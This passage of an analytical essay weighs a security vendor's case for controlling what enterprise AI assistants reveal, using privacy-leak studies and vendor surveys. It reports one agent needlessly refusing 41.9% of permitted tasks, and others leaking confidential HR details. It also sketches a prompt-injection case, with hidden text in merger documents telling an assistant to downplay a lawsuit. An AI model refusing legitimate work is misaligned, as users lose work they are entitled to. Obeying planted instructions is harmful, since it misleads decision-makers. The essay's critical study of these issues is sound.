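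In the December 2024 keynote, Yu used the OODA loop for the same purpose, renaming its four stages sensing, sense-making, decision-making and acting. He said AI belongs in sense-making and can help a little with decisions by suggesting options, but people should think of it as "completely separate" from acting. He distinguished AI from automation, which companies can apply to any of the stages. He warned that AI agents join all four stages without a stop.

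Yu expected companies to skip stages anyway, so he matched controls to the stages they hand over to machines. If software goes straight from sensing to acting, people need a way to stop it quickly and perhaps reverse it. His example is a system that automatically blocks everything on a threat feed, until an entry on the feed covers the entire internet. If the machine also does the sense-making, the company needs to validate its assumptions, document its processes and do a lot of regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. If the machine makes the decisions too, a particular person has to be responsible and accountable for them.

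For the merger, this would let an assistant summarise the other company's accounts and suggest a price, while the board decides and people carry that out. If the company instead let an agent choose when to send the announcement to staff, somebody would have to be accountable for the timing.

But limiting AI to sense-making doesn't fully protect the decision. Raghavan and Schneier find risks at every stage of the same loop, including the early ones. Attackers can hide instructions in what a model observes, or poison the training data that shape how it interprets its input. Suppose the other company's documents contain hidden text that tells the assistant to play down a lawsuit. The board would still make the decision itself, with a named person accountable, but it would be relying on misleading information. Yu's separation still helps, because it gives the board time to ask its own lawyers.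 Raghavan and Schneier likewise warn that a faster loop leaves less time for verification.

Yu would also have some AI systems restrain others. At the end of the keynote he borrowed Ron Westrum's classification of organisations as generative, bureaucratic or pathological. Yu thinks that every organisation contains all three and that its AI should too. Generative AI makes money, bureaucratic AI slows the generative AI down so that people can step in, and pathological AI can pull the kill switch. A startup might want mostly the first, and an operator of critical infrastructure more of the other two. People would choose the balance, but a system that decides when to stop another is still exercising some judgement, which fits a little awkwardly with a slide that leaves "why" to humans.

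Milovanovic goes further, writing that in time "we must teach AI a version of wisdom", meaning an encoded understanding of values, ethics and human discretion. The post draws on Yu's appearance in the Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast episode *Can We Teach Machines Discretion?*, but the sentence is not Yu's. According to the episode's notes, discretion "feels like a uniquely human concept".

How far this departs from Yu's slide depends on what the assistant has to decide. Checking whether someone is on the merger list takes no wisdom. But suppose the head of internal communications, who isn't on the list, asks for help drafting answers to staff questions about a merger. The chief executive may have told her about the merger this morning, or she may be trying to confirm a rumour. Milovanovic wants assistants to take a user's intent into account, which here would mean judging whether she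 is honest. The assistant could instead decline and pass her request to whoever keeps the list. That leaves the judgement with an accountable person, but if she did need the answer, she has to wait.

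## Is there evidence that controls at the knowledge layer work?

Researchers have tested much of what Yu's argument assumes about language models, namely whether they draw sensitive conclusions from harmless records and whether they can judge whom to tell. But nobody appears to have published an independent test of Knostic's product. The evidence on the share of oversharing that comes from badly set permissions is weaker and consists mostly of vendors' surveys and Microsoft's guidance.

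### Conclusions from harmless records

*SPARC* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal details from people's online writing without having memorised it. The study used 520 real Reddit profiles with eight personal attributes.

Newer models also reveal such details in messages they write for other people. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as personal assistants. Each assistant's memory described one of ten invented people in 27 ordinary statements and three records that pointed to something sensitive, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, for example about a hotel booking. A second model, acting as the recipient, saw only the message and the reply and tried to guess the sensitive fact. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant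 could complete without the sensitive records. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the recipient's success rate when those records were missing.

When the instructions asked for privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but one of the recipient's three guesses was still correct in 25.2% of cases. The figure was about 16% for both Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away, so the rate for a single reply is probably lower. One reply asked a travel coordinator for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which a filter for the word "diabetes" would let through. The result supports Yu's view that protecting a conclusion differs from protecting a record, but it also shows how hard the conclusion is to protect. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) similarly found that models gave away a secret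 word through the themes of their stories, despite instructions to keep it secret.

The evidence on company secrets, Yu's main worry, is more mixed. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) invented sixteen firms with public records and asked 128 questions about their private affairs, including hiring and pending deals. Four language models and two other systems tried to answer, but for 56 of the questions, none of them ever gave the right answer.

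Much of their success on the rest was guesswork. Al Ameen breaks down a system's score like this:

score = (share of questions the records answer × share of those the system gets right) + share it gets right by luck

Suppose 30 of 100 questions can be answered from the records, and a model gets 20 of those right. If it also guesses 20 of the other 70 correctly, it scores 40%, but only half of its correct answers come from the records. In Al Ameen's test, always giving the most common answer would have been enough to get most of every system's score. An employee who asks an assistant about layoffs might get a guess that any outsider could have made.

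A company's calendars and budgets probably reveal more than its public records, so this test may understate what an enterprise AI assistant could work out. Al Ameen had also used the sixteen firms to develop an analysis tool, which makes them a poor sample of real companies.

Al Ameen also tried a defence that replaced a revealing statement with a true but vaguer one. When only one document contained a fact, this hid the fact from all four language models and required 40% less editing than deletion. So there are less restrictive ways to control information than blocking access to a file. It's less clear that this defence would help in the layoffs example, where no single record contains the secret.

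### How much oversharing is a permissions problem?

Microsoft's guidance mostly treats oversharing as a problem of permissions and labels. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot, which makes existing access "far more visible and efficient".

*From Oversharing to Optimization* (2024), by alexpozin on Microsoft's Copilot blog, lists five common causes of oversharing. Four are sharing settings that are too broad or inconsistent, and the fifth is a lack of sensitivity labels. In the post's example, an employee asks about the company's structure and gets confidential details of a coming reorganisation. This is very similar to Knostic's layoffs story, but Microsoft's remedy is to fix the settings.

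Microsoft recommends scanning for content that is unlabelled or too widely shared, starting with the most sensitive sites, and having the owners of each site correct it. Companies need to repeat the exercise because sharing links accumulate and new people join groups. Microsoft acknowledges that tighter permissions may affect people who relied on overly broad access. It blames the problem on customers' settings and sells tools for correcting them, so it has an interest in this account.

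Surveys suggest that many organisations have problems with data access to correct. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, cites a Syskit survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK. In it, 76% said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools that use Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% reported a thorough review of permissions and oversharing risks beforehand. Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* found sensitive information in close to 60% of the records that organisations shared with all their staff. Syskit and Concentric AI both sell products for managing such risks, so they have a commercial interest in these findings.

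Nearly one in three organisations that use AI in Microsoft 365 have had it expose data, according to a ShareGate survey described in HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*. To test Yu's argument, we would need to know how many of these leaks would have happened with correct permissions, and none of these sources gives that number. Their examples are mostly permission failures. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that the video was a joke and cites experts who see the real danger in how much employees already have permission to see. But leaks by inference may be underreported, because nobody opens a file that looks out of bounds and the employee may not realise that the answer was secret.

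### Can a model judge whom to tell?

Researchers usually use contextual integrity to test whether a model can judge whom to tell. Schneier and Ottenheimer count this principle as part of integrity. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory, whether a flow of information fits the norms depends on the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Need-to-know is one such norm. The same medical note can properly go to HR but not to the rest of the employee's team. Mireshghallah and colleagues applied the theory to language models in 2023, and most tests since then have used everyday situations.

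*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Microsoft, applies the test to office work. In each of its 125 tasks, an employee asks an AI agent to send something to a boss, a subordinate, a colleague, another department or an outsider. The agent searches simulated emails, chats and meeting notes, which normally contain four items the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't get. The researchers recorded how often the agent disclosed at least one forbidden item and what share of the necessary items it passed on.

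GPT-5 leaked something in 27.8% of cases and passed on 93% of the necessary items. Grok-3 leaked in about half of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rate of the nine models, at 15.8%, but passed on only 53% of what recipients needed. Models leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates. When the user listed sources for the agent to consult without first removing the sensitive ones, as a well-meaning employee might easily do, GPT-5's leak rate nearly doubled and it left out more of the necessary items.

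These models are more than a year old. The test also depends on someone's judgement of what information each recipient should get, and human annotators agreed with the labels in 82.5% to 95% of cases. A company writing a need-to-know policy would probably face similar disagreements.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested fifteen somewhat newer agents in a simulated workspace with six applications, such as a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios included items the agent had to share and items it had to withhold. Twelve agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers had searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so they use the rates to rank agents, not to estimate everyday risk.

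The study also shows why leak rates alone can mislead. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios, not far above Claude Opus 4.7's 13.7%, but it refused 41.9% of the tasks, while Opus refused 1.7%. These refusals were needless, since every task included something the agent was supposed to share. GPT-5.4 leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nothing and included all the required items in 96.6% of scenarios, but leaked in 98.3%.

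An agent can be both fairly useful and fairly discreet, as Opus was. Opus did worse when it had to operate the applications itself, leaking information in six of the fourteen runs where it produced a message or other output. In the same part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential HR information about three employees into a status update for a colleague. This is the kind of disclosure Yu describes, and the agent made it without having to infer anything.

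### What controls on answers cost

Several of these studies also tested ways to make the models leak less information. The figures in the table are comparable only within a row, because each study measures leaks and usefulness differently.

| Study | Control | Models | Leaks, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | An instruction to protect privacy | GPT-6.1-Sol | 40.8% → 25.2% (recipient can guess the fact) | 95.1% → 94.8% |
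| Fu and colleagues | An instruction to consider the sender, the recipient and each item | GPT-5 | 27.8% → 22.1% | 93.0% → 84.9% |
| Goel and Gurevych | An instruction to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing | Average of three | 51.7% → 16.2% (of tasks not refused) | 63.2% → 86.3% |
| Goel and Gurevych | A separate model that removes sensitive items from the draft | Average of three | 37.7% → 10.2% | 63.3% → 22.5% |

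The best result came from making the agent think about the recipient first, which reduced leaks and made its answers more useful. This is the clearest support for Yu's view that controls at the right layer needn't sacrifice usefulness. But the result may not hold in companies, because Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar instruction for office tasks and found a smaller benefit and a real drawback.

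The separate filter's results are the most worrying for anyone selling guardrails. It removed between 1.3 and 2 items from each draft, including some that the recipient needed, because it had no information about the task. Yu predicts that controls on data will make an assistant less useful, and here a control on answers did the same. Knostic's guardrails are supposed to account for a user's role, function and intent, which should help, but the company would have to publish similar figures to show how much.

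*ARBITER* (2025) describes a system closer to Knostic's. The system considers the user's role when it retrieves documents, and it checks both the question and the answer. It enforced access correctly 85% of the time on synthetic data, which, according to the paper, isn't yet good enough for deployment.

None of this deals with the series of harmless questions that Yu calls "dancing around". In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested a defence much like the monitoring that Milovanovic recommends. They divided records among several AI agents so that nobody could learn a secret from any single agent. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the three models blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive requests. When the agents tried to work out the questioner's aim, the three models blocked 89% to 97%, but success on legitimate requests fell from 65–76%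 to 53–62%.

The agents did better when they pooled their histories of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer. They blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive requests and succeeded on 66% to 70% of legitimate ones. Monitoring can therefore work in a small artificial setting, although about a third of legitimate requests still failed. This approach also requires the agents to share what each user has asked, which may be difficult for a company whose assistants come from several vendors.

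### Knostic's own evidence

Yu's company sells the controls he recommends, so its claims need outside support. Milovanovic writes that Knostic can detect oversharing risks in less than a day, but the post gives no figures for how many secrets Knostic protects or how many legitimate answers it refuses. Some of the company's marketing describes ordinary permission problems. Knostic's *Copilot is oversharing your enterprise data* offers an assessment of which permissions a customer needs to change. According to the notes for SC Media's *AI Is Oversharing and Leaking Data*, a podcast episode that Knostic sponsored, AI search tools speed up the discovery of "improperly secured sensitive files".

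Yu's estimate that oversharing stalls AI deployments at 70% of enterprises has no known survey or other source behind it. The post that reports it also discusses Yu's appearance on the Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast, giving the episode's title as "AI Discretion and the Oversharing Problem" and its date as 13 March 2025. The podcast lists episode 654 as "Can We Teach Machines Discretion?", and the listing doesn't mention the 70% figure. The SC Media episode has a title closer to the one in the post, and its news items date it to about mid-March 2025, so the post may have mixed up the two episodes. The SC Media episode's notes don't give the figure either.

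A survey published in July 2026, too late to be Yu's source, came close to his number. CoreView, another vendor, asked 279 Microsoft 365 decision-makers and found that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears about confidential SharePoint data (Mitchell, 2026, *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks*). The survey doesn't support Yu's diagnosis, since CoreView's chief executive blames "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up" (*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, Infosecurity Magazine).

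Many of the organisations that hesitated may also have delayed deployment rather than stalled, since ShareGate found that 93% of organisations had deployed Copilot at least partly. Others had reasons to wait besides oversharing. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner, only 6% of respondents had finished a pilot and were moving to large-scale deployment. Goss, Cain and Roth (2024), in *Copilot for Microsoft 365*, named oversharing and security as significant concerns, but also found that 72% of respondents reported trouble fitting Copilot into daily routines. According to Moore's *Gartner: Microsoft Copilot hype offset by ROI and readiness realities* (2025), the Gartner analyst Dan Wilson said in May 2025 that most organisations were "waiting it out" to see where Copilot made sense, and that it was still hard to show a return on the investment. Even if 70% of enterprises did stall,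 oversharing may not have been the main reason for many of them.
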